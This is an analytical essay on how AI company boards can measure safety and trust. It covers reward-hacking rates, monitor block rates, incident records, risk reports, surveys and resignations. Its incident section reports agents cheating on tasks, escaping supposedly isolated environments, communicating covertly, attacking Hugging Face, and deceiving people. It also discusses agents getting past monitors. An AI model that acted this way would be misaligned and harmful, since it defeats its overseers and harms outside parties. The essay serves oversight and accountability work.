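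The rate at which AI agents cheat when working alone may not hold when they work in a team. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated too, though such agents rarely cheated alone. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 percent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. A developer that tests its agents singly but deploys them in large groups therefore measures a rate close to 2 percent and misses the higher rate among agents with cheating neighbours.

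A low rate is good evidence of how a single agent behaves on tasks like those in the test, under similar instructions. It is less clear whether it predicts behaviour in more dangerous situations. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that small offences are a sign of worse to come. Faisal supports this view with Anthropic research from August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. A high rate is therefore a strong warning, but a low rate is weaker reassurance, because a model that is honest about storage space might not be honest when more is at stake.

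A model's ranking on cheating does not necessarily carry over to other hazards. Google's newest Gemini models, which trail on cheating, were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

### Blocked actions

In September 2026, in the same disclosure as its safety compute share, Anthropic published safety figures from real work rather than from tests with invented tasks. One of its monitoring systems checks what an AI agent is about to do and can stop or change the action. In August the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions and found that this system had blocked about 0.002 percent of them, or 1 in 47,000, IT之家 reported.

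A low block rate can mean that agents rarely try anything dangerous, or that the system misses most of what they try. If every blocked action really was dangerous, then

true rate = block rate ÷ share of dangerous actions that the system catches

Anthropic's figure is therefore compatible with very different amounts of danger.

| Share caught | True rate of dangerous actions | Dangerous actions per billion | Missed per billion |
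| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1 in 47,000 | 21,000 | 0 |
| Half | 1 in 23,500 | 43,000 | 21,000 |
| A tenth | 1 in 4,700 | 213,000 | 191,000 |

False alarms have the opposite effect because they inflate the measured rate. If half of the blocked actions were harmless and the system caught only half of the dangerous ones, the two errors would cancel and the true rate would still be 1 in 47,000.

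The same ambiguity affects trends. Suppose the block rate falls to 1 in 94,000 next year. Anthropic might have trained better-behaved agents, or its agents might have become better at getting past the monitor. The agents might also be taking twice as many trivial steps, such as opening files, which would halve the rate without reducing the number of dangerous actions.

A company can separate these explanations only if it knows what share of dangerous actions its monitor catches. Companies usually measure this with a drill, in which staff plant dangerous actions and count how many the monitor stops. If it stopped 150 of 200, the share caught would be about three-quarters and the true rate about 1 in 35,000. Even this estimate is probably too favourable, because planted actions may be easier to spot than real ones. A director shown a block rate should also ask for the latest drill result.

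Anthropic has a second system that reviews what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review the roughly 50 with the highest priority. The value of those reviews depends almost entirely on how accurate the ranking is. If 100 of the flagged transcripts each week were serious, people would see about one every 20 weeks if the ranking were no better than chance, and 50 every week if it were perfect. Reviewing a small random sample of the other 99,950 would help show how well the ranking works.

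### How much research Claude leads

The amount of work these systems must monitor is growing quickly. Anthropic's research automation index measures Claude's role in the company's AI R&D, using a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI leads the work, doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. Claude led about 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. It was at least a collaborator on more than 90 percent, and none of the sampled work was fully autonomous.

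To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the most specific level. Claude then researched how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned each a level of automation.

Both the sampling and the rating could distort the result. Work that leaves a written record is easier to sample than a conversation at a whiteboard, and it may also be easier to automate, which would make the 26 percent too high. Roughly 64 percent of the work falls between "collaborates" and "leads". If the rater placed a tenth of that work one level too low, the true figure would be about 32 percent. An error of the same size in the other direction would make it about 20 percent. Claude might also share blind spots with the model it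 is rating, or overstate its own part in the work. Having people rate a few hundred of the tasks without seeing Claude's answers would test for this at little cost.

Errors of this kind are too small to explain the rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent, if Anthropic used the same method in both months. A higher figure means that more of the company's research depends on agents whose actions people mostly don't see, but it isn't a safety result in the way a cheating rate is. If agents make ten times as many decisions and the monitor is still as accurate as it is now, it will miss ten times as many dangerous actions.

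The index also doesn't measure how much Claude speeds up the work. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks and hardly shorten a project if people still did the slowest parts. Speed matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic clarified in April that this means progress in overall capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In August the company said AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

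The nonprofit evaluator METR then made its own assessment with extensive access to the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work is probably responsible for most of the acceleration. This rate is uncomfortably close to the threshold, although the policy uses an earlier baseline period and only part of the acceleration comes from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so readers can't fully examine the reasoning.

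### Incidents

*OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments in 2026 and hacked into companies. The two companies' disclosures are very hard to compare.

OpenAI's case was a single large event in July. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at the company investigating it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

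Anthropic reported finding three incidents in the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or 1 in 47,002, according to a letter from Rep. Greg Casar's office, which has been pressing the company for details. This rate isn't comparable to the nearly equal share of agent actions that Anthropic blocked in August, because a single run can contain many actions.

Anthropic had three times as many incidents as OpenAI if OpenAI's event counts as one, but OpenAI had more than 200 times as many as Anthropic if each attacking agent counts separately. Neither comparison is fair, because the first ignores severity and the second treats one coordinated attack as hundreds of unrelated failures. In the letter, Casar also asks which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic can now affirm that there were no other incidents. Without those answers, nobody can tell whether the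 company searched where problems were most likely or where searching was easiest.

A useful incident record has to separate several things that a bare count runs together.

| Field | What to record | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | The damage, and whether anyone can undo it | OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company |
| Near miss | How much worse the event could have been, and what prevented that | An Anthropic model tried to obtain funds, and Casar's office asked how close it came |
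| Exposure | The runs, chats or hours in which the failure could have occurred | 141,006 runs |
| Time to discovery | How long the problem lasted before someone noticed | Eleven months for a gap in Anthropic's biological safeguards |
| Discoverer | The company, the victim or an outside tester | Hugging Face disclosed the July attack five days before OpenAI confirmed its part |

Scales for grading the severity of harm from AI agents already exist. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts and uses an AI model to grade their severity. About 41 percent involved no real damage and 38 percent a recoverable loss. In 17 percent, recovery took real time, effort or money, and in 3.4 percent (121 cases) the harm was irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people are more likely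 to post about a deleted database than a minor error, so the percentages are weak evidence about agents in general. The scale is sensible, and a company could apply it to events it has investigated.

An event can be graded by the damage it did or by how close the agent came to what it would need to start running outside its developer's control. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* also highlights cases that came close in this second sense. In 25 of its cases an agent both overstepped its instructions and deceived someone, and in 5 an agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. In none did an agent effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence. By this standard, an agent caught quietly copying a password can deserve more attention than one that deletes a customer's files by mistake, even though it did less damage, because a safety team can learn more from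 it about what could go badly wrong.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a public register that separates incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which could. Its entries include *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026). The distinction is useful for assessing lapses like the one in Anthropic's biological safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. The 133 million figure is the number of unfiltered chats, not the number of dangerous events. If one in ten million contained a serious request for help, there would have been about 13. Contractors are probably less likely than the general public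 to make such requests, but the company would have to search the chats to know how many there were.

Exposure also affects how to interpret a trend. If Anthropic found six incidents in a million runs next year, the count would have doubled while the rate fell from 21 to 6 per million. A company that started looking harder could see both figures rise and appear less safe even if its models had improved, so it should report how it searched as well as what it found.

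Some incidents come to light only because outsiders report them. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* covers a British evaluation, published in August, in which agents built on both companies' models took unauthorised actions online. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists the group's report that agents in another organisation's evaluation attempted exploits on its website on three occasions in October. A developer's record of what it noticed on its own systems would omit such cases. A low incident count is good news only if the systems were used heavily, the search for incidents was thorough, and outsiders could report what they knew.

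### Dated goals

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap measures whether the company does what it said it would do. Version 3.0 of the company's frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced the roadmap in February 2026. Each goal has a target date, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company calls the goals "ambitious but achievable" and accepts that missing them would "reflect poorly" on it.

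The clearest success so far is in red-teaming, the practice of attacking one's own safeguards to find their weaknesses. Anthropic set a deadline of January 1, 2027 to develop methods that would find more than its bug bounties, in which it pays outsiders for successful attacks. It declared the goal met on October 19, 2026, having built an automated attacker and tested it against its classifiers for biological weapons. The test used eight questions from the bounties and three generations of classifier. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 question-classifier pairs and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

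This result is unusually easy to check, because Anthropic fixed the goal and the deadline in advance and compared the system with people on the same problems. However, the 24 pairs reuse the same eight questions, so they amount to fewer than 24 independent trials. Anthropic also set the test, that the findings be "more substantial in aggregate", and itself judged that they had met it. The result shows that the company has become better at finding holes in its safeguards, but it doesn't show that there are fewer of them, because a better attacker will find more weaknesses in the same classifier. To show that the classifiers have improved, Anthropic would have to test each new generation against the same attacker and report how much harder it is to break.

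The other goals had mixed fates.

| Goal | What Anthropic reported |
| --- | --- |
| Write an internal report on how data retention affects safeguards | Finished in March; decided in May not to set a follow-up goal |
| Complete the first phase of two experimental security projects by May 15 | Moved the date to September 30; "broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | Counted its Advanced AI Framework, a policy proposal, as fulfilling the goal in July |
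| Check systematically that Claude follows its constitution, the document describing how it should behave | Carried out in part; retired in October |

Anthropic explained each change, which is more than readers can expect from most corporate plans. It delayed the security projects to work on defences it considered more urgent. It admitted testing its arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped a routine check of its training data because the check "surfaced nothing beyond" what other reviews had already caught. That may have been sensible, but as with a low block rate, the result could mean either that there was nothing more to find or that the check was too weak to find it. Planting some known errors in the data would have shown which was true.

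How much the remaining goals can show depends on their wording. By July 2027, Anthropic aims to achieve a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements. If the list had 40 items, outsiders couldn't say whether 24 would be enough. By January 15, 2027, it will publish either a proposal on how governments could limit the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to. The company can miss that goal only by publishing neither, whereas the red-teaming goal was stronger because the automated system could have lost.

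Outsiders see a redacted roadmap, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the full version and can count how many goals the company met on the original date, rescheduled or dropped. A good record would show that the company can organise and deliver difficult work, but not that it chose the work that mattered most for safety.

### The argument in the Risk Report

No single measure covers every way a model could cause a catastrophe, so Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports. The second appeared on August 14, 2026, runs to 186 pages and covers the period to mid-July. A post on a security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes four threats and how the company's ratings for them have moved:

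- The rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low".
- The rating for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons also rose, in retrospect, after the discovery of the eleven-month gap, but not above "low".
- The rating for automated R&D stayed at "low", but Anthropic holds it with less confidence because its models now score near the top of the best tests, which can no longer measure further progress.
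- The rating for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons did not rise.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason for the first change. The measures in this section can therefore affect one another, as when an incident count changes an overall judgement.

The part on misalignment has the most formal structure. It divides the risk into several types and treats each as the product of three probabilities. It then explains why most of those probabilities are low through a series of claims, each with its own evidence. The most important claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. The report gives its overall judgement in words rather than as a number.

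As an invented example of such an argument, suppose a catastrophe requires a model to have a harmful aim, be able to hide it, and find an opportunity to act on it. If the probabilities are 50, 2 and 10 percent, the risk is 0.1 percent. If the evidence about hiding is weak and the probability that the model can hide its aim is actually 20 percent, the risk rises to 1 percent. The second and third probabilities may also be linked, since a model that can deceive its overseers is more likely to be trusted with important work. If such a model has a 50 percent chance of finding an opportunity, the risk is 5 percent.

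This form lets a critic say exactly where the argument fails. Someone who accepts the evidence about monitoring but doubts the claim about covert capabilities can trace how that doubt affects the conclusion, which a single score out of ten would not allow. However, the verdict is vague. One director might take "low" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 10,000, and both would agree with the report. The change from "very low" to "low" shows that the assessed risk rose, but not by how much. Anthropic's policy page says that Risk Reports "quantify risk", and even a wide range, such as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 500, would come closer to doing so.

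The date of any such rating also matters. The October version of the roadmap page still describes the risk of catastrophic sabotage as "very low", but that passage is dated February 22, so a new investor would be reading a rating that predates the evidence in two later reports.

A favourable Risk Report shows that the company made an argument it found convincing. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic's promise to make a good argument, writing, "They decide what is a good argument." Anthropic has since given outsiders a larger role. Version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, allows the Trust to request an external review of a Risk Report and requires the Trust to approve the reviewers. METR has reviewed the August report.

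The bad news in the document may be its most persuasive feature. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz calls the lapses the document discloses "rather alarming" but is moderately reassured, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and hadn't expected the company to reveal them. His reassurance depends on Anthropic not leaving out the worst. An outcome measure that has already worsened for the company publishing it would deserve more trust than one that can only improve.

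## Measuring the trust of customers, staff and the public

In late 2025, the polling firm YouGov asked nearly 52,000 Americans, on Anthropic's behalf, which institutions they trusted to make decisions about AI. The survey fell within an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological safeguards, but nobody had found the gap yet, so the answers couldn't reflect it. Disclosing the gap later gave people a reason to trust Anthropic less, even though closing it made the company safer.

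Surveys, renewals and resignations are evidence of whether people trust a company to act well, while cheating rates and incident records are evidence of whether it deserves that trust. Measures of trust reveal most about the company when the people concerned can see what it does. Researchers inside a developer often know whether it cuts corners, and a large customer can test its models and question its security staff. Most of the public know the company only through news and advertising.

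A board needs to track both how much people trust the company and whether it deserves that trust. A developer that nobody trusts will lose customers and researchers even if it is careful, and one that is trusted more than it deserves can take risks that people would have opposed had they been better informed.

### Customers

Customers show trust mainly by staying and spending. Analysts combine the two in net revenue retention:

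net revenue retention = this year's revenue from last year's customers ÷ last year's revenue from the same customers

PitchBook (2026), a firm that researches private companies, estimated in June that Anthropic's figure was between 140 and 170 percent. It also counted more than 1,000 customers with contracts worth over $1 million a year.

Net revenue retention can be high even when a company has lost the trust of many customers. Suppose 100 customers each paid $1 million last year. Twenty leave after a safety scandal, and the other 80 increase their spending to $1.75 million each as they use AI for more of their work. Revenue from the original group rises from $100 million to $140 million, so net revenue retention is 140 percent even though a fifth of the customers have left. A director should also ask what share of customers stayed and which large accounts left.

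Large accounts are useful evidence of trust because a company about to spend $1 million has good reason to investigate its supplier. But the number of large accounts also rises when heavier use takes an existing customer's spending from $900,000 to $1.1 million, which may have nothing to do with trust.

Spending can also fall for reasons unrelated to trust. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that companies were increasingly worried about the cost of AI. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, 40 percent reported cost savings from AI of less than 10 percent. A customer that halves its Claude budget over such concerns may trust Anthropic as much as before.

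Unhappy customers don't always spend less. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some of Claude's heaviest users complained in April that its performance had declined. Anthropic also faced an outcry that month over a product test that users feared would lead to wider price changes. Yet Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) found that neither demand nor revenue had slowed. Customers may stay because switching is inconvenient or because they think rivals are no better, so a loss of trust can take time to show up in sales.

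A company has to ask customers why they buy, because guesses can be misleading. In February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology because it refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Claude's usage then jumped, and it briefly topped the US App Store. According to Axios, the standoff had appealed to both AI safety advocates and Trump's critics, and download counts can't show how many users came from each group.

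The reasons buyers give can overstate how much they care about safety, since few will call it unimportant when they give up nothing by saying it matters. A company gets more honest answers if it makes buyers choose. It could ask them to rank safety against price and quality, or ask whether they would pay 10 percent more for a model that cheats half as often.

Anthropic presents safety to investors as both a strength and a source of risk. The cover of its prospectus links the company's legal form to its commitment to AI safety, and a spokesperson has said the company wants "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes several of the risks listed further into the prospectus. The Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and customers might delay purchases,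 forgo them or demand extra contractual protections. Anthropic also warned that its models are getting better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how well aligned they are may decline. If that happens, customers will have less evidence from the company to go on and will have to rely more on its reputation.

Requests for contractual protection would be a good measure of customers' trust. A customer that insists on a right to audit, or on a higher limit on the supplier's liability, usually has to give something up in return, so the request is stronger evidence of worry than a survey answer. Anthropic's lawyers could track the share of large contracts in which customers ask for such terms.

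### The public

In June, Anthropic (2026) published the first results of its survey series, the Anthropic Public Record. YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over from its online panel between November 1 and December 11, 2025. It set quotas within each state and weighted the answers to match the population by age, gender, education, and race or ethnicity. The margin of error is 0.6 percentage points nationally and up to 9.1 points for individual states.

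Only 15 percent of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. The figure was 19 percent for state and local government, 20 percent each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43 percent for independent experts. When asked what would best ensure that AI serves humanity, 47 percent put legal liability for AI companies among their top three choices, 44 percent chose putting safety ahead of growth, and 27 percent chose slowing development for safety's sake.

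The 15 percent figure does not measure trust in Anthropic, because the question was about AI companies as a group. It also concerned the power to make decisions about AI, and someone might trust Claude with a spreadsheet but not trust Anthropic with that power. The other 85 percent did not all express distrust, since some answered "don't know".

The public's worries also differ from those in Anthropic's Risk Reports. Of the respondents, 64 percent worried about job loss and 56 percent about becoming mentally dependent on AI. Fewer mentioned AI "going rogue" than mentioned crime, surveillance or terrorism. A company could therefore win trust by protecting jobs while the risk of a catastrophe grew.

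The national trust figure could rise without anyone changing their mind. About 6 percent of Americans used AI every day both at work and at home, and they trusted every institution more than other people did. In an invented example, 35 percent of these heavy users and 14 percent of everyone else trust AI companies, so the national figure is about 15 percent. If heavy users grew to 30 percent of the population and both rates stayed the same, the national figure would reach 20 percent. To detect this, Anthropic would have to report each group separately in every survey wave. It can't assume that later adopters will be as trusting as early ones, who tend to be enthusiastic about new technology.

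A company that pays for a survey chooses the questions, the answer options, and whether and when to publish the results. Hiring YouGov protects against a badly drawn sample but not against those choices. Publishing such a low score counts in Anthropic's favour, though the score reflects on the whole industry. Anthropic also used the publication to repeat its proposals for mandatory safety testing and for government power to block dangerous releases, which the findings help to support. A survey that asked about Anthropic by name, with a promise beforehand to publish the answer, would be a harder test.

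An independent poll can check the company's results only if the questions match. Someone may trust AI companies to make a useful product but not to protect personal data or to decide how society uses AI. A trustee who finds 15 percent in one survey and 30 percent in another should compare the wording and dates before concluding that either pollster made a mistake. The date matters here because YouGov finished its interviews more than seven months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic treats the results as a baseline.

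Because the public trusts independent experts most, experts' opinions of the company are also worth tracking. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that prominent AI safety figures broke with Anthropic in the months before its listing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that many researchers he knows consider it the company most likely "to get everyone killed". One person's acquaintances are a poor sample, but asking a fixed list of safety researchers the same questions about each developer every year would show how widespread that view is and whether it is spreading.

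### Staff

Staff know far more than the public, so their trust is better evidence of how a company behaves. The company could survey them on whether they think management would delay a profitable release for safety, and whether they would feel safe raising a concern. The board should see the results by team, because 90 percent of all staff might say yes while only 40 percent of the people who test the company's models do.

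Staff surveys also miss everyone who has already left. If 60 of 100 researchers trust management and 20 of the other 40 resign, the share who trust it rises from 60 to 75 percent, even though no one has changed their mind.

A second measure is how often staff use reporting channels. Anthropic's Transparency Hub describes three channels for safety concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggestions, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promises confidentiality so that staff can speak without fear of retaliation, but it gives no usage figures.

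The total number of reports would be ambiguous. If nobody reports a breach in a year, there may have been none, or staff may think that reporting is useless or dangerous. The share of reports made anonymously would be more informative, since a rise could mean that staff had become afraid to give their names. The time staff wait for an answer and the share of reports that led to a change would also be more informative than the total.

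Departures are the most public measure of staff trust. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who trained new models at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. He accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. The Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him and that neither company immediately replied to the agency's questions.

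Senior people at Anthropic then largely agreed with Coxon. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct. Dario Amodei wrote that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", while setting out how Anthropic would keep building. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), concludes that Amodei and Coxon never disagreed about the facts. If so, the resignation revealed little new about the danger, but it showed that someone with inside knowledge rejected the company's response to it.

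David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced in *The Atlantic* on October 3 that he had quit after three and a half years at the company, calling its culture "broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that releasing products and then fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He wants safeguards as rigorous as a nuclear plant's. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. That doesn't address his main point, because a company can improve its safeguards after every failure and still have larger failures.

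A trustee who reads OpenAI's safety reports should probably give Robinson's testimony more weight than a count of resignations, since he knew how the company produced them. The count itself is hard to interpret for several reasons:

- **Size.** Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, so even 20 resignations over safety would be 0.4 percent of its staff. The same 20 could be a fifth of a safety team of 100.
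- **Motive.** OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers that autumn over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. A simple count would put them in the same column as Robinson, though nobody has reported a connection.
- **Silence.** Employees who expect valuable shares have a reason to stay, or to leave quietly. Coxon resigned two months before his stock options would have vested, according to Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but it also suggests that others with the same worries may have stayed.
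- **Destination.** Coxon had left OpenAI earlier in 2026 because Anthropic had a better reputation for safety, as Philbrick (2026) noted in Slate's newsletter. A measure of researchers moving between rivals would have counted him as a success for Anthropic until he quit.

A count of departing employees' concerns is a better measure of staff trust than the publicity those employees attract. Coxon's posts had 169 million views within days, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's when he left OpenAI in 2024. Leike had led the team that OpenAI gave too little compute, so he had at least as much to tell. Anthropic's trustees could learn more by interviewing every departing safety researcher and asking whether they had raised their concerns internally and what happened next.

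### Governments

Officials can demand evidence that nobody else outside a company can see. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, began investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported in October that the agency had confirmed the subpoenas, which are about possible violations of consumer protection law.

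The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic each run to more than 50 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC wants documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials. With these, it could compare what a company told its customers with what its staff knew at the time, and so test whether the company had earned its customers' trust. The agency also planned to make executives testify, and Axios reported later in October that it had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

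An investigation shows that officials have doubts, but it doesn't establish that a company did wrong. This investigation can't be used to rank the developers because it covers several of them. It followed a series of incidents, some of which the companies had disclosed themselves, and a developer that kept its incidents secret might have attracted less attention. A director should therefore record whether each case has reached an inquiry, a formal complaint, or a settlement or judgment, and give the most weight to settlements and judgments.

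Governments can also distrust a company for being too cautious. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Department of War designated it a "supply-chain risk". A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and called the government's actions retaliatory. A divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. A count of hostile government actions would treat this dispute, which arose because Anthropic kept a limit on its models, the same as the FTC's investigation, which concerns whether a company has been careful enough.

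A single trust score would hide differences between groups. Anthropic lost federal customers and gained new users by refusing the Pentagon, and a score that averaged the two reactions could show no change.

| Measure | Source | What moves it | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Net revenue retention | Company accounts | Usage, prices, budgets, quality | Customers who left while others spent more |
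| Requests for contractual protection | Company lawyers | Worry about liability, security or politics | Small customers, who can't negotiate |
| Public trust | Opinion polls | News, wording, growth in AI use | Problems that nobody has disclosed |
| Staff trust | Internal surveys | Management's conduct, who has left | People who resigned |
| Safety reports by staff | Reporting channels | Number of problems, fear, faith in a response | Concerns that staff keep to themselves |
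| Departures over safety | Company records, public statements | Conscience, share awards, rival offers | People who stay or leave quietly |
| Investigations | Regulators | Incidents, publicity, politics | Misconduct that officials haven't heard about |

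## Weighing safety against growth

A board that measures growth, margin, trust and safety has to decide what to do when some improve and others worsen. It can use its judgement, weight the figures and add them up, convert them all into money, or refuse to go ahead when any one is too low. A public benefit corporation's duty to balance allows any of these methods, although they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same year.

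### The balanced scorecard

In 1992 Robert Kaplan, an accounting professor at Harvard, and David Norton, a consultant, published *The Balanced Scorecard* in the *Harvard Business Review*. They had spent a year studying how 12 companies measured performance. They thought managers who watched only financial results learned about problems too late, because this year's profit depends heavily on earlier decisions. Their scorecard puts a few measures under each of four headings: financial results, customers' opinion of the company, internal processes, and the ability to innovate and learn.

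Kaplan and Norton later linked the headings in a chain of cause and effect. Better-trained engineers make fewer mistakes, so more customers renew their contracts and profit rises. If renewals fall while profit is still rising, the board has an early warning. The board can also see when a manager has improved one measure at the expense of another, for example by cutting testing time to launch sooner.

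In a business, this chain ends in profit. Robert Kaplan adapted the scorecard for nonprofits in 2001 by putting the mission at the top and treating money as a means to it. He also pointed out that a charity has two kinds of customer, the donors who pay for the service and the people who receive it.

Neither version quite fits an AI company with a public mission. Its investors expect a return, so profit is more than a means to the mission, and many of the people its models could harm are neither customers nor donors. The company could put its mission and financial results side by side at the top and add a heading for people who never deal with it. That would give it a fuller picture, but still no rule for choosing between its mission and its financial results.

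### Jensen's objection

The economist Michael Jensen thought this missing rule was a fatal flaw. In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001), he argued that a manager with several objectives has no objective. Suppose a board tells a manager to maximise both profit and market share. A better product may raise both for a while, but eventually the manager can gain more customers only by cutting prices below the most profitable level. The instruction doesn't settle whether to cut them. The manager can defend either choice, so the board can't hold him to account.

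Jensen accepted scorecards as a way of learning what makes a company valuable, but he objected to using them to judge managers, because they give no overall score. He wanted managers to maximise the company's long-run market value, and to treat staff and customers well to the extent that doing so raised that value.

His objection applies strongly to Anthropic. The board can cite safety if it delays a model, or, if it releases the model, Dario Amodei's argument that Anthropic raises the whole industry's standards more effectively from the frontier. Mowshowitz lists criticisms by Nathan Calvin, including one of an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better. But if growth counts both as growth and as a contribution to safety, very few releases will look like mistakes.

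Jensen's rule is a poor alternative here, because he left harm to outsiders for governments to deal with, and Anthropic itself has argued that laws haven't caught up with AI. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argue in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017) that shareholders care about more than money, and that some harms are much easier to avoid than to repair. For example, shareholders who hate gun violence may want their shop to stop selling high-capacity magazines, because donating the profits wouldn't undo a shooting. Hart and Zingales would let shareholders vote on such questions, but Anthropic's public shareholders usually can't change the result of a vote.

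A board can also answer Jensen by stating how its objectives relate to each other. A manager who knows how much profit the board would give up for a point of market share, or the lowest profit it will accept, can make a decision and be held accountable for it. The board has to record this rule before the decision, because otherwise the manager can later choose whichever rule suits the result.

### Weights and gates

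Suppose an AI company scores its growth, margin, trust and safety from 0 to 100 and weights them equally. These are invented results for two years.

| | Growth | Margin | Trust | Safety | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year one | 60 | 50 | 70 | 80 | 65 |
| Year two | 100 | 70 | 70 | 40 | 70 |

The overall score rises by five points even though safety halves. Equal weights are less neutral than they sound, because they let a point gained in growth make up for a point lost in safety. Here, the 40-point gain in growth cancels the whole fall in safety, and the gain in margin raises the total.

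The obvious remedy is to give safety more weight. If safety has weight *w* and the other three measures share the rest equally, the totals are

year one = 60 + 20*w*

year two = 80 − 40*w*

The two years score equally when *w*, the weight on safety, is one-third. A board that gave safety 30 percent of the weight would prefer year two, by 68 to 66, while one that gave it 40 percent would prefer year one, by 68 to 64. Two boards can therefore disagree about whether the company improved, even if both say they give safety more weight than anything else.

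The scales that convert results into points matter as much as the weights. Someone has to decide what growth rate earns 100 points, and if the same growth in year two had earned 80, the mean would have been 65 in both years. A director who wants to know how much safety counts should therefore ask what scales the company uses.

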